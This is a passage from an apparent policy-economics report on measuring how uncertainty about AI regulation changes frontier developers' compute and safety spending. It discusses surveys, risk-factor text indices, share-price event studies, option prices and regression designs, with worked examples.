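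Keeping ten firms' answers secret is also hard. If two developers account for most of a published total, each can subtract its own figure and get a good estimate of the other's. Developers won't want rivals to learn their spending plans, and sharing such plans could raise competition concerns. Publishing rounded percentages or broad ranges would reveal less.

A statistical agency would be well placed to collect the answers, especially if the law barred it from showing them to regulators. The US Census Bureau has already put questions in the Atlanta format to about 50,000 manufacturing plants, and Britain's Office for National Statistics has put them to about 25,000 firms. The Bank of England and the University of Nottingham run a similar monthly survey, which proved especially useful for tracking firms' uncertainty about Brexit.

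Repeating the survey would show how each developer responds as its expectations change. If the developer in the first example came to think the rule had a 90% chance of passing, the settled cases would average 83. If it then planned to spend 81, the effect of uncertainty would have shrunk from −7 to −2, as expected when the outcome is nearly certain.

Surveying ten firms about five rules every quarter would produce 200 sets of answers a year, but far fewer independent tests of the firms' forecasts. If all ten developers give a bill a 70% chance of passing and it fails, their errors all come from the same vote. Researchers would need to follow many rules over several years to learn whether the developers' probabilities are accurate.

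Once a rule is settled, researchers can compare the developer's plan with what it actually spent. Suppose the rule passes and the developer spends 96 after predicting 80. It may have exaggerated the rule's effect, or demand may have grown 20% faster than expected, in which case it might have spent 132 without the rule. Each survey should also record expected revenue so that researchers can adjust for surprises in demand. They can never directly check the developer's prediction that it would spend 110 without the rule, because the rule passed. But some other rules will fail, and researchers can then check what developers predicted for that outcome. If a developer repeatedly predicts large cuts and never makes them, researchers have good reason to discount its next answer.

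## Measuring the effect from filings and company statements

Anyone can read what developers have already told investors, regulators and the public, whereas a survey of ten developers needs their cooperation. Some of these statements go back years, and companies can face legal penalties for errors in some of them. But companies write them to raise money, avoid lawsuits or influence lawmakers, so a researcher has to know each document's purpose before counting the words in it.

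### What each document has to contain

When an American company sells shares to the public, it must disclose anything a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to buy. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) explains that the company must also include a section on risk factors, with a concise account of how each risk affects it. Annual reports have a similar section.

| Document | What it has to contain | Who can be liable for errors |
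| --- | --- | --- |
| Share-offering prospectus | Finances, major contracts, risk factors | The company, even for honest mistakes; also directors, signing officers and underwriting banks, unless they checked with reasonable care |
| Annual report | Audited accounts, known trends, risk factors | The company and its executives, usually only if they misled investors knowingly or recklessly |
| Earnings call | No set contents | The company and the speakers, on the same basis, with extra protection for forecasts |
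| Safety framework | Under California law, how a large frontier developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks | The developer, which faces civil penalties |
| Statement to legislators | Whatever they ask about | Anyone who knowingly lies to a congressional investigation |

*Simplified from US law.*

Executives who make forecasts on an earnings call get legal protection if they point listeners to a written list of what could go wrong, usually the risk factors in the company's filings. A long list therefore lets them speak more optimistically. This protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so a company going public has a reason to be especially cautious in its prospectus.

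Executives have the most freedom when they make predictions to legislators. If a chief executive testifies that a bill would drive research abroad, and the research stays, nobody can easily prove the executive was lying.

Frontier developers have not yet produced many of the documents with the strictest rules. Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so its first annual report should come in 2027. Researchers who need several years of annual reports or earnings calls have to use those of the hyperscalers and suppliers such as Nvidia.

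### Turning text into a number

Gulen and Ion's estimate of how policy uncertainty affects investment relies on an index that Baker, Bloom and Davis published in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016). They search ten large American newspapers for articles that contain at least one term from each of three groups. *A Machine Learning Based Regulatory Risk Index for Cryptocurrencies* (2020) lists the terms:

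- "economic" or "economy";
- "uncertain" or "uncertainty";
- "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House".

Suppose a newspaper publishes 4,000 articles in a month and 40 of them match, a share of 1%. Newspapers differ in how often they write about policy, so the researchers divide each newspaper's share by the standard deviation of that share over time. If the standard deviation is 0.25 percentage points, the newspaper scores 4. They average the scores of the ten newspapers and rescale the result so that its long-run average is 100. If every newspaper scored 4 in a month and the long-run average score was 2, the index would be 200.

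Baker, Bloom and Davis also had people read about 12,000 articles and judge whether each one discussed uncertainty about economic policy. An index built from these judgments had a quarterly correlation of 0.86 with the automatic one, which is a good result for such a simple method. The automatic method can still miscount individual articles. For example, it would count a report that Congress had ended the uncertainty about some economic rule.

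In *Firm-Level Political Risk*, Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019) scored each company from transcripts of its earnings calls, whereas a newspaper index gives every company the same score. They compared political texts, such as a politics textbook, with non-political ones, such as an accounting textbook, to find two-word phrases typical of politics. Then they counted how often those phrases appeared within ten words of "risk", "uncertainty" or a synonym, giving more weight to the most distinctively political phrases, and divided the total by the length of the transcript.

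Companies with higher scores later invested and hired less, and spent more on lobbying. Hassan and colleagues also measured whether the words near political phrases were positive or negative. This helps separate uncertainty from bad news, which is roughly the distinction between uncertainty and expected burden. The separation is imperfect because executives often mention both in the same sentence.

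### What the existing AI indices measure

*The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) provides the closest existing index for AI. The index follows the Baker, Bloom and Davis method, but counts articles that mention artificial intelligence, the economy and uncertainty together. ESCoE's *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy* reports that the index rose sharply after GPT-4's release in March 2023, after new AI governance measures in late 2023, and during a debate about AI costs and global competition in early 2025.

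Only one of those three rises was clearly about regulation, so the index by itself is a poor measure of regulatory uncertainty. Reyes finds that it correlates only to a limited extent with established measures of economic uncertainty, which suggests that it captures something new but can't show what. Reyes also tries to separate uncertainty about AI from good or bad news about it. A later policy brief by Reyes (2026) reports that higher AI uncertainty lowers share prices, wages and hours worked, while employment and industrial production stay close to normal, but none of these outcomes is a measure of spending on compute.

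*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tracks four kinds of news about AI risk and finds that companies whose shares are more sensitive to one of the four tend to invest more. The paper suggests that this kind of news may signal clearer AI policy. That is plausible, but the explanation came after the result, and companies that invest heavily could be sensitive to AI news for many other reasons.

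Research on annual reports has a different weakness, which is that a company may copy a competitor's warning because its lawyers think leaving it out would be dangerous. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) counts AI terms in five years of annual reports from American listed companies and compares the business description with the risk factors. It treats a mention among the risk factors as evidence that the company considers the risk significant, which a copied warning would not show.

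Language models can avoid some of the errors of keyword searches. In *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) used one of OpenAI's smaller models to score the geopolitical risk in about 5 million newspaper articles from 1960 to 2025. They report fewer false matches than with keywords. The same approach could distinguish an article about a pending AI bill from one about whether chatbots will replace lawyers. However, a language model's training text includes how past policy disputes ended, which could affect how it scores articles written before those outcomes.

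Private conversations are another source. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) builds an uncertainty index from an Australian programme of talks with businesses. The index moves partly in line with newspaper-based indices but reflects little of the uncertainty in financial markets. Companies have less reason to try to impress investors in these talks, although they may still hope to influence policy.

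### An index for AI rules

A useful index of AI regulatory uncertainty would count passages that name a particular rule and express doubt about it. One list of search terms, for the rules, could include "export controls", "AI Act", "pre-emption", "moratorium", "interconnection" and "model licensing". A second list, for doubt, could include "unclear", "pending", "awaiting guidance" and "could be reversed". A passage would count if terms from both lists appeared within, say, 20 words of each other.

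Researchers would need to exclude several kinds of passage:

- doubt about AI demand or technology that mentions a rule only in passing;
- legal disclaimers at the start of a call;
- sales talk from companies whose customers buy products to cope with new rules;
- text repeated from the previous quarter's filing.

Researchers should also score executives' prepared remarks separately from their answers to questions. If an analyst asks about a moratorium, the executive has to discuss it, even if the company had not been considering it.

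Two people should then read a sample of passages without knowing the date or the company, and compare their judgments. The sample should include some passages that the search didn't select. Suppose the search selects 500 of 20,000 passages. The readers check 100 of the selected passages and find that 60 express doubt about an AI rule, so about 300 of the 500 probably do. They also check 1,000 of the other 19,500 and find 10 that the search missed, which implies that it missed about 195 in total. The search therefore found roughly 300 of 495 relevant passages, or 61%.

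That could be good enough if the errors stayed constant, but they may not. If a powerful new model leads more companies to discuss AI and uncertainty, the search might select 1,000 passages while the number of relevant ones stays at 300. The index would double even though doubt about regulation hadn't changed. The readers should therefore check a new sample every quarter.

Researchers could also record what each passage expresses doubt about (whether a rule will pass, what it will require, when it will apply or how officials will enforce it) and whether the company names an action it has taken in response. "We moved the project to Oklahoma" is much better evidence of an effect than "we are monitoring developments".

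The final test is whether the index predicts new compute contracts and new sites over the next year, excluding spending under older contracts. Researchers would have to account for revenue growth, since companies both discuss regulation more and buy more compute as they grow. They shouldn't assume that a higher score means less investment, since some companies build early, but they can expect the index to be more strongly related to investment in new sites than in chips.

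To avoid choosing terms that fit only by chance, researchers could build the term lists from 2023 and 2024 text and test them on text from 2025 and 2026. Five large companies would produce only 40 earnings calls over the two test years, and one policy shock could affect all five at once. Adding chipmakers, neoclouds and data-centre builders would help.

### Anthropic's 93 pages of risk

A simple count of risk disclosures can be a misleading measure of regulatory uncertainty, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. The company devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, including what it calls an "evolving and uncertain regulatory and political environment" (Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*). It also had about $900 billion of purchase and lease obligations. Anthropic's size and prominence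 are a more likely explanation for both figures than a link between regulatory uncertainty and investment.

The length of the risk section means little by itself. Jay Ritter, an IPO scholar quoted by CBS News, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. After a close reading, thezvi calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate.

Counting single words isn't much better. *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) notes that "scrutiny" appears more than 30 times in the filing and compares this level of attention to what tobacco and social media companies once faced. But Anthropic uses the word for several problems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a passage in which the company says its policy positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Elsewhere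 the scrutiny concerns the environmental effects of data centres, investors' views on its social policies, or bad publicity. Thirty uses in 335 pages is about one every eleven pages, and we can't tell whether that is high without the same count for other companies.

Anthropic's political warnings to investors are more specific. It says officials might investigate it, enforce rules against it more strictly than against its rivals, or treat it worse in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* points out that companies routinely warn about policy changes. SpaceX, for example, warned that it could lose business if its relations with US agencies worsened. Anthropic's warning is broader because the company thinks the government's attitude could also affect its commercial customers and partners.

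Besides the June order, Anthropic had recent experience with the Defense Department's supply-chain designation, which it was fighting in court. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning therefore has a basis in experience, but it gives no probability. A company can write "could" whether the chance is 1% or 60%. It also doesn't have to report what it would have bought without the risk, which is what a researcher wants to know.

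Facts in the prospectus are more useful than its warnings. Mint reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which limits the direct loss from a federal boycott. Anthropic also told investors that it was expanding its data centre network abroad to reduce its exposure to American moratoria, rule changes and power failures (TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*). That statement links a risk to a decision that outsiders can check. A rising foreign share of new capacity would make the explanation more credible, though Anthropic may also want sites closer to its foreign customers.

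### Warnings that never expire

Investors who lose money can sue a company for leaving out a risk but rarely have grounds to sue it for listing too many. An asset manager quoted in Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* wants more than "risk factors written to protect against liability". The threat of lawsuits also makes companies slow to delete old warnings. If Anthropic dropped its warning about export controls and the Commerce Department then issued another order, investors would ask why the company had removed it.

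New events also make the text longer. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. Lawyers therefore have good reason to add an account of each incident while keeping the general warning. If a company adds five pages of regulatory warnings a year and deletes one, its section will be 20 pages longer after five years, even if the rules are no less certain than before.

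Measuring changes in the text instead of its length partly solves this problem. Brown and Tucker (2011) compared the discussion of results in each company's annual report with the previous year's version and found that companies whose circumstances had changed more also changed the text more. Comparing risk factors in the same way would filter out most of the boilerplate repeated from year to year. Deletions deserve particular attention because removing a warning carries some legal risk. If several companies remove a warning soon after Congress settles the rule it concerns, they probably believe the uncertainty has been resolved.

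Omissions are also hard to interpret. Raimonde notes that SpaceX didn't mention climate change in its first prospectus and later added water scarcity as a risk. The company's need for water is unlikely to have changed much between the two versions, so a researcher who treated the addition as a new risk would be measuring a change in drafting.

### Reasons that companies give, and reasons they don't

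In spring 2025, Microsoft said it was pausing some data-centre construction, including a $1 billion project in Ohio, and Amazon had reportedly slowed some of its leasing. Marketplace's *Doubts rise about AI data center investment amid economic uncertainty* reports that neither company publicly blamed tariffs or higher costs. Tariffs were a plausible cause, since data centres use a lot of imported steel, cooling equipment and chips. One investor thought tariffs and other rising costs had made his kind of data centre at least 20% more expensive to build. But a possible recession or slow adoption of AI by other businesses could also explain the slowdown.

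A text index would record no effect of policy uncertainty in either case, because the companies mentioned none. That could be correct, but a company may also avoid blaming tariffs so as not to annoy the government, or avoid admitting that demand looks weak so as not to alarm shareholders. The AI Diffusion Rule was pending at the time, but it restricted foreign sites, so it gave little reason to pause a site in Ohio. Without the companies' internal forecasts, the cause of these slowdowns should be recorded as unknown.

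ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes many foreign digital rules, claims in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* that Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was uncertain how to comply with the Digital Markets Act. The Act is an EU law that restricts the largest online platforms.

Uncertainty may well have contributed to Microsoft's late launch, but ITIF also describes the harm as engineers moving from product development to compliance. The law would require that work even if Microsoft understood every requirement. ITIF's figure of 590,000 hours of engineering work at Meta also measures compliance work. To support the claim about uncertainty, a researcher would want to see what Microsoft wrote when it decided to delay, and whether it launched the product soon after regulators clarified the law. Even this evidence wouldn't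 show that Microsoft had spent less on compute.

An index would therefore score the Microsoft and Amazon slowdowns as zero and the European launch as one, although the evidence about the cause is weak in every case. OpenAI's explanation of the Stargate UK pause is slightly better evidence because it came from the company, but OpenAI cited energy costs as well as regulation.

Contracts can also give companies a reason to blame regulators. Raimonde reports that Oracle cited force majeure in September 2026 after environmental groups' opposition and regulatory setbacks made it harder to power a New Mexico campus intended for OpenAI. A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. A permit refusal might qualify, while poor planning or a lack of money usually would not. Oracle's account may be accurate, but the company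 had a legal reason to emphasize the regulatory setbacks. A researcher could compare the account with the permit record and the progress of Oracle's other sites.

### When ordinary work becomes safety work

Safety spending is easier to exaggerate because companies choose what counts as safety. Suppose a developer has 60 safety staff and renames a 40-person spam and fraud team "AI safety" shortly before a vote on an AI bill. It can truthfully report that its safety staff has grown by 67%, although it has hired nobody. A text index would also record more discussion of safety. To measure the real change, a researcher would have to follow the same teams before and after the renaming, or count specific work, such as how many models the developer tested for a particular danger.

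Safety frameworks have a similar problem because developers can rewrite them. Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic committed to defining level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company had not published the full definition of level 4 as promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original approach, and that its current framework set capability thresholds for level 4.

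A researcher who read only the 2025 version would find no broken promise, while reading only the 2023 version would lead them to overestimate what Anthropic still had to do. Comparing dated versions shows when a commitment changed and whether a new rule was expected at the time, although neither version shows how much Anthropic spent.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, makes company statements harder to compare over time. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies now face penalties for breaking promises that were once voluntary, so their lawyers may prefer cautious wording. Vaguer language after 2025 could therefore reflect the new liability rather than a smaller safety effort.

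### What companies tell different audiences

A researcher can look for these biases by comparing what a company tells different audiences about the same rule. Anthropic's statements over about a year show how much the emphasis can vary.

| Audience | What Anthropic said | What it could gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California lawmakers, 2025 | It supported SB 53 | A reputation for responsibility, and perhaps a mild rule in place of a harsh one |
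| The public, June 2026 | A slowdown might benefit the world if global peers agreed and someone could enforce it | Influence over policy, at little cost unless others agree |
| Investors, October 2026 | Uncertain rules and political retaliation could harm its business | Protection against lawsuits |

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, and that White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using fear to shape regulation in its favour. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company would have preferred a single federal standard but backed the state law because Congress had made no progress. The June post came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

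These statements are compatible, because a company can want a clear rule and still fear an unpredictable government. Support for SB 53 fits the idea that some developers will accept a modest burden in return for certainty. But a researcher who used only the prospectus might conclude that Anthropic wanted less regulation, while the policy statements alone might not show how much it worried about selective enforcement.

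The comparison works better when a company makes claims about its own spending. Suppose a developer tells legislators that an audit law would cut its research spending by 20%, and tells investors in the same month that it expects a cut of 2%. If the law passes and the best estimate of the actual cut is 5%, the developer overstated the effect to legislators by a factor of four and understated it to investors. One such case could be an honest forecasting error. If the same pattern appeared for several rules, a researcher could discount the company's testimony by a similar amount.

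Statements that go against a company's interest deserve more weight. If a developer lobbies against a bill but tells its lenders that the bill won't change its building plans, what it tells the lenders is probably closer to what it believes, although it also has a reason to reassure them. If the developer admitted to legislators that a rule had not changed its spending, that would be even better evidence, because it would weaken the developer's own case.

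## Measuring the effect from prices and spending data

Investors lose money if they misjudge what a rule will cost a company, so share prices are harder to slant than company statements. Spending records show what a company bought. Researchers have used both to study regulation, but apparently not yet to measure how uncertainty about AI rules affects frontier developers' investment.

### The closest existing estimates

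No published study appears to estimate how much regulatory uncertainty changes developers' spending on compute or safety. For safety, the closest evidence is the interview research that Deng and colleagues reviewed, which doesn't measure amounts. For compute, the closest studies examine share prices or other kinds of uncertainty.

Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, scored companies by how often AI terms came up on their earnings calls, then compared how their shares performed after President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. Over the next ten trading days, the most exposed fifth of companies did 1.84% worse than the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for market movements. The standard error was about 0.7 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance. The gap shrank when Shen left out large firms, which suggests that investors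 expected regulation to fall mainly on companies already well advanced in AI.

The order imposed some duties and told agencies to work out others, so the gap could reflect cost, uncertainty or both. Ten trading days is also long enough for unrelated news to have affected prices. Shen's window starts the day after the order, by which time prices may already have reacted. The study doesn't measure the companies' later spending.

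Shen also finds that, among large firms, those with high AI exposure earned 0.67% to 0.99% a month more than standard models predict between 2009 and 2024, and attributes the excess return to regulatory risk. If investors demanded an extra 8% a year to hold these shares, data centres would be much harder to finance. But the companies may have done better than investors expected. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) makes this point about AI-sensitive shares, which would have earned high returns if AI advanced faster than the market foresaw. Shen still finds a gap of 0.45% to 0.73% a month using option prices, which reflect investors' expectations, but this doesn't show that regulation causes the gap.

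An IMF working paper, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), finds that companies with a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher stock returns around the time the EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The apparent reason is that experience with EU rules would help them handle a new one. A rule can therefore raise a company's share price relative to its rivals' without giving it any reason to invest more.

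Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, separates uncertainty from good news about AI and finds that share prices fall by about 0.3% after a rise in AI uncertainty. A study that does not separate the two can easily get the direction wrong, because prices then appear to rise.

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) isolate changes in uncertainty about climate policy that other economic news is unlikely to explain. They find that when this uncertainty rises, investment and research spending fall more at firms with greater exposure to climate change. The same approach could work for AI rules, although there are far fewer frontier developers to compare.

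### What an event study can detect

An event study estimates how far a share price moved beyond what the wider market explains. For company i on day t, the unexplained part, or abnormal return, is

AR = R − α − β × M

where R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual daily return when the market is flat. If β is 1.2, α is zero, the market rises 1% and the share falls 2%, the abnormal return is −3.2%. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over the days around the announcement.

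The estimates of α and β come from trading before the event. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) suggests using about a year of prices, ending two days before it. *The Price of Permission* (2026) ends its estimation period 30 trading days before the event. The longer gap is safer when studying AI rules, since leaks in the last few weeks before the event could distort the estimates of normal behaviour.

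Suppose a developer's shares typically move 2% a day for reasons of their own. Over a three-day window, the standard error is 2% × √3, or 3.5%. Averaging several companies helps less than one might expect, because the same AI news moves all of them. With N companies and a correlation of ρ between their abnormal returns, the standard error of the average is

3.5% × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N).

With five companies and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 2.7%. The average then has to move by about 5% before a researcher can tell it from noise at the usual 95% standard. The true effect has to be about 7.5% for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

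| Design | Standard error | Smallest move distinguishable from noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Five companies | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Fifty companies | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Five companies, ten unrelated events | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Five companies, after removing shared AI movements | 1.1% | 2.1% |

*Three-day windows, 2% daily volatility and a correlation of 0.5. The last row assumes that shared AI movements explain all of the correlation.*

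Adding events makes the estimate much more precise than adding companies does, but only if the events have similar effects. Removing price movements common to all AI shares also improves precision when studying an order against a single developer. It would be a mistake for a rule that affects the whole industry, because it would remove most of the rule's effect along with the noise.

Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed, so a 5% move in its share price would be $100 billion. The June order against its models cost it very roughly $460 million in sales, or 0.02% of its value. Even if investors expected one such order every year forever, the lost sales would be worth only about $4.6 billion at a 10% discount rate, or 0.2% of its value. A researcher who found no share-price reaction to an order like this would therefore learn very little.

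The available shares aren't ideal either. Anthropic's began trading only in November 2026, so they won't have 250 trading days of price history until about November 2027, and OpenAI isn't listed. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have long price histories but also large businesses that AI rules barely affect. If frontier AI made up a fifth of Alphabet's value, a rule that cut that part's value by 10% would lower the share price by only 2%.

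Other news can also arrive in the same window, as it did the day after the midterm elections. Model releases are a particular problem because they move AI shares and can prompt government action. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 three days before the June order. Researchers should exclude rule dates that fall close to a major release or an earnings report, although that leaves them with fewer events.

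### Expected cost and uncertainty in one price

A share price reflects both the average cost investors expect from a rule and any discount they demand for not knowing the outcome. Suppose a developer will be worth 100 if a bill fails and 90 if it passes, and investors put the chance of passage at 70%. The average is 93, but investors dislike the risk and pay only 92.

If the bill passes, the shares fall from 92 to 90, or 2.2%. An event study would put the cost of the rule at 2.2% instead of the actual 10%, because investors had already priced in most of it. If the bill fails, the shares rise from 92 to 100, or 8.7%. Researchers couldn't tell from either change that, of the 8 points missing before the vote, 7 were due to expected cost and 1 to uncertainty.

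The shares would gain an average of about 1.1% on the day of such a vote, because the discount disappears whichever way the vote goes. With a standard error of 2.7% per vote, a researcher would need nearly 50 similar votes for a good chance of detecting that gain, and Congress won't hold that many on frontier AI any time soon.

### Options and prediction markets

Option prices can show uncertainty before a vote. An option is worth more when the share price might move a lot before the option expires, so one that expires just after an important decision should cost more than one that expires just before it. Kelly, Pastor and Veronesi compared options in this way to reach their finding about elections and summits. Ho, Kagkadis and Wang point out that options are well suited to isolating the price of a particular risk.

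Suppose a share normally moves 2% a day, and an option on it covers 21 trading days, including the day of a vote. The option's price implies a total variance of 105, in squared percentage points. The 20 ordinary days account for 20 × 2², or 80, which leaves 25 for the day of the vote. Investors therefore expect a typical move of about 5% that day, the square root of 25.

That 5% measures how uncertain the outcome is, not how costly the rule is likely to be. It equals C × √(p(1 − p)), as with the earlier $10 million rule, where p is the probability of passage and C is the share of the company's value that the rule would destroy.

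A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can supply p. For the same option price, a 50% chance of the rule implies that C is 10% and investors expect a cost of 5%, while a 90% chance implies that C is about 17% and they expect a cost of 15%.

Options are most useful for measuring uncertainty when everyone knows the date of the decision. For the permit pause promised in Texas from 19 January 2027, a researcher could compare options on data-centre builders that expire on 15 January with those that expire on 22 January. The governor-elect has already announced her plans, so any difference would mostly reflect doubt about the terms. Options are much less useful for measuring fear of another sudden export order, because the order could come on any day and the fear would slightly raise the price of all of them.

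Both prices also need some correction. Investors pay extra for protection against bad outcomes, so the 5% probably overstates the move they expect. Smaller builders' options may trade too rarely to give a reliable price. The price in a prediction market with few traders can differ somewhat from the best forecast, and payouts depend on the contract's wording. A contract on a Texas "moratorium", for instance, might pay out for a pause in air permits but not for one in grid connections.

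Even perfect market prices would show only what investors think. To find out whether developers invest less, a researcher has to combine these estimates with spending data.

### A regression for spending

A difference-in-differences study compares how spending changed in a group that a rule affects with how it changed in a group that the rule affects less. It treats the second group's change as what would have happened to the first without the rule. To separate uncertainty from expected cost, the regression needs a term for each:

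Y = a + g + b(E × U) + c(E × B) + dX + e

- Y is the new capacity that a company commits to, or that a site gains approval for, in a given quarter.
- a is a separate constant for each company or site, which absorbs lasting differences such as size.
- g is a separate constant for each quarter, which absorbs changes common to all of them, such as national demand for AI.
- E is exposure, the share of the company's or site's planned capacity that the rule would cover, measured before anyone proposed the rule.
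- U is uncertainty about the rule that quarter, or C × √(p(1 − p)).
- B is the expected burden that quarter, or C × p.
- X stands for other things that vary over time, such as local electricity prices or the company's revenue, and d for their effects.
- e is whatever the regression can't explain.

The researcher wants to estimate b, the effect of uncertainty on the most exposed companies or sites compared with unexposed ones. The term c is the equivalent effect of expected burden.

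The two effects can be separated only if U and B sometimes move in opposite directions, which happens only when a rule's probability of passing is above 50%. Rules that came close to passing are therefore the most informative, but most bills never get that close.

The best published example to follow for a site-level study is a simpler regression with a single on/off term for a new law. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) tracked data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. In that period, 71 of those countries adopted limits on sending personal data abroad that were at least as strict as the GDPR's. Firms that can't send data abroad have to process it at home, so such laws could increase local building.

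On average, the countries that tightened their rules gained 0.68 more data centres a year, or 21% of their earlier average. But the standard error was 0.97, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 1.2 to a rise of 2.6. The result was clearer in countries whose industries sell more directly to consumers, where the increase was 1.3 a year, or about a third.

The estimate is imprecise because data centres open unevenly. Countries opened none in 68% of the country-years studied, while the most opened by one country in a year was 189. A similar study of the 50 American states would probably be even less precise, unless the effect was very large. Kässi and Lehdonvirta also measure the effect of stricter laws rather than uncertain ones, but their checks on the comparison are still useful for an AI study.

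### What can spoil the comparison

If developers respond to a threatened pause by building in another state, the regression overstates the national effect, just as the GDPR estimate would if deals moved to the United States. Such moves seem to be common. In Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*, Professor Aldrich argues that developers who face organised local resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." Cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, but a project cancelled in one county may have reopened elsewhere under another name.

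Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested for relocation by comparing total openings in each country's neighbours before and after its law changed, and found no shift. That test would miss moves to more distant places, and an American developer can easily choose a state a thousand miles away. A better test is to add up each developer's new capacity across all states. If the total holds steady while the exposed sites lose capacity, the developer has moved its investment.

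Developers may also react long before a rule takes effect. Iacoviello, in *Quantifying deregulation and its economic effects*, finds that a news-based index of deregulation runs eleven months ahead of one based on official documents. A researcher who measures from the date a rule becomes official could count nearly a year of reactions as part of the "before" period. The distortion is worse if developers rush to make commitments before the rule. Suppose a developer normally commits 100 a quarter but commits 120 in the quarter before a rule and 80 in the quarter after. Comparing the two quarters shows a fall of 40, although the total over both quarters is still 200.

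Older contracts hide the effect instead, so the researcher should count contracts in the quarter when the company signs them.

Leasing can make regulatory uncertainty appear to reduce a developer's compute when it doesn't. If an uncertain rule leads a developer to rent a data centre instead of building one, its capital expenditure falls by the full cost of the building, but it may use just as much compute. Under American accounting rules, a signed lease that hasn't begun appears only in the notes to a company's accounts. Researchers should add these leases to the developer's own purchases and leave out the landlord's spending on the same site.

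Changes in demand are harder to control for because they may affect the exposed group most. The quarterly constant removes the effect of a rise in AI demand only if the rise affects everyone equally, but places with many planned data centres attract both faster growth and more proposals to restrict the centres. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* similarly warns that simple estimates exaggerate how many local jobs data centres create because they ignore growth that had already begun.

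One remedy is to compare against something that the same demand or policies would affect but the rule would not. Kässi and Lehdonvirta used cryptocurrency mining sites, which fall outside personal-data laws but could benefit from the same government support for data centres, and found no response there. Mining sites wouldn't work as a comparison for the Texas grid pause because it covered them too.

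Another remedy is a triple-difference design, which adds a second comparison within each place. Jin and colleagues compared industries that rely more and less on personal data, in both Europe and the United States. After the GDPR, rounds with American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries, relative to the other groups. For a data-centre pause that applies only above a size limit, suppose approvals in the affected state fall by 30% for large sites and 10% for small ones, while both rise by 5% elsewhere. Because the pause doesn't cover small sites, 10 points of the fall for large sites probably had some other cause in that state, so the estimated effect of the pause is 20 points. The method fails if developers shrink their sites to get under the limit, because the rule then increases approvals for small sites.

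Finally, rules that start at different times can bias the estimates from a standard regression. If Texas pauses permits in January and Georgia in June, the regression may use Texas as a comparison for Georgia, even though Texas's own pause is still having an effect there. Kässi and Lehdonvirta avoid this by using only places that have no such rule yet as comparisons. Such places will become harder to find, because most states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

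### Which spending to count

A good measure responds soon after the news and reflects decisions that cost real money. No single measure does this for every rule.

| Measure | When it should respond | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New compute commitments | Within a few months | One huge contract can dominate a quarter |
| Permits and grid deposits | Within weeks or months | Speculative and duplicate applications |
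| Chip orders | Within a few months | Mostly secret, and prone to stockpiling |
| Revised spending guidance | At the next earnings call | One figure covers every project |
| Capital expenditure | After one to three years | Mostly old decisions, and excludes many leases |

New commitments are the best measure of a developer's total compute. If a company doesn't report them, a researcher can estimate them by subtracting what it owed at the start of the quarter from what it owes at the end, then adding what it paid in between. A developer that owed 500, paid 20 and now owes 540 has signed about 60 in new contracts. Cancelled contracts and revised estimates also affect the result, so the researcher needs to check the notes to the accounts.

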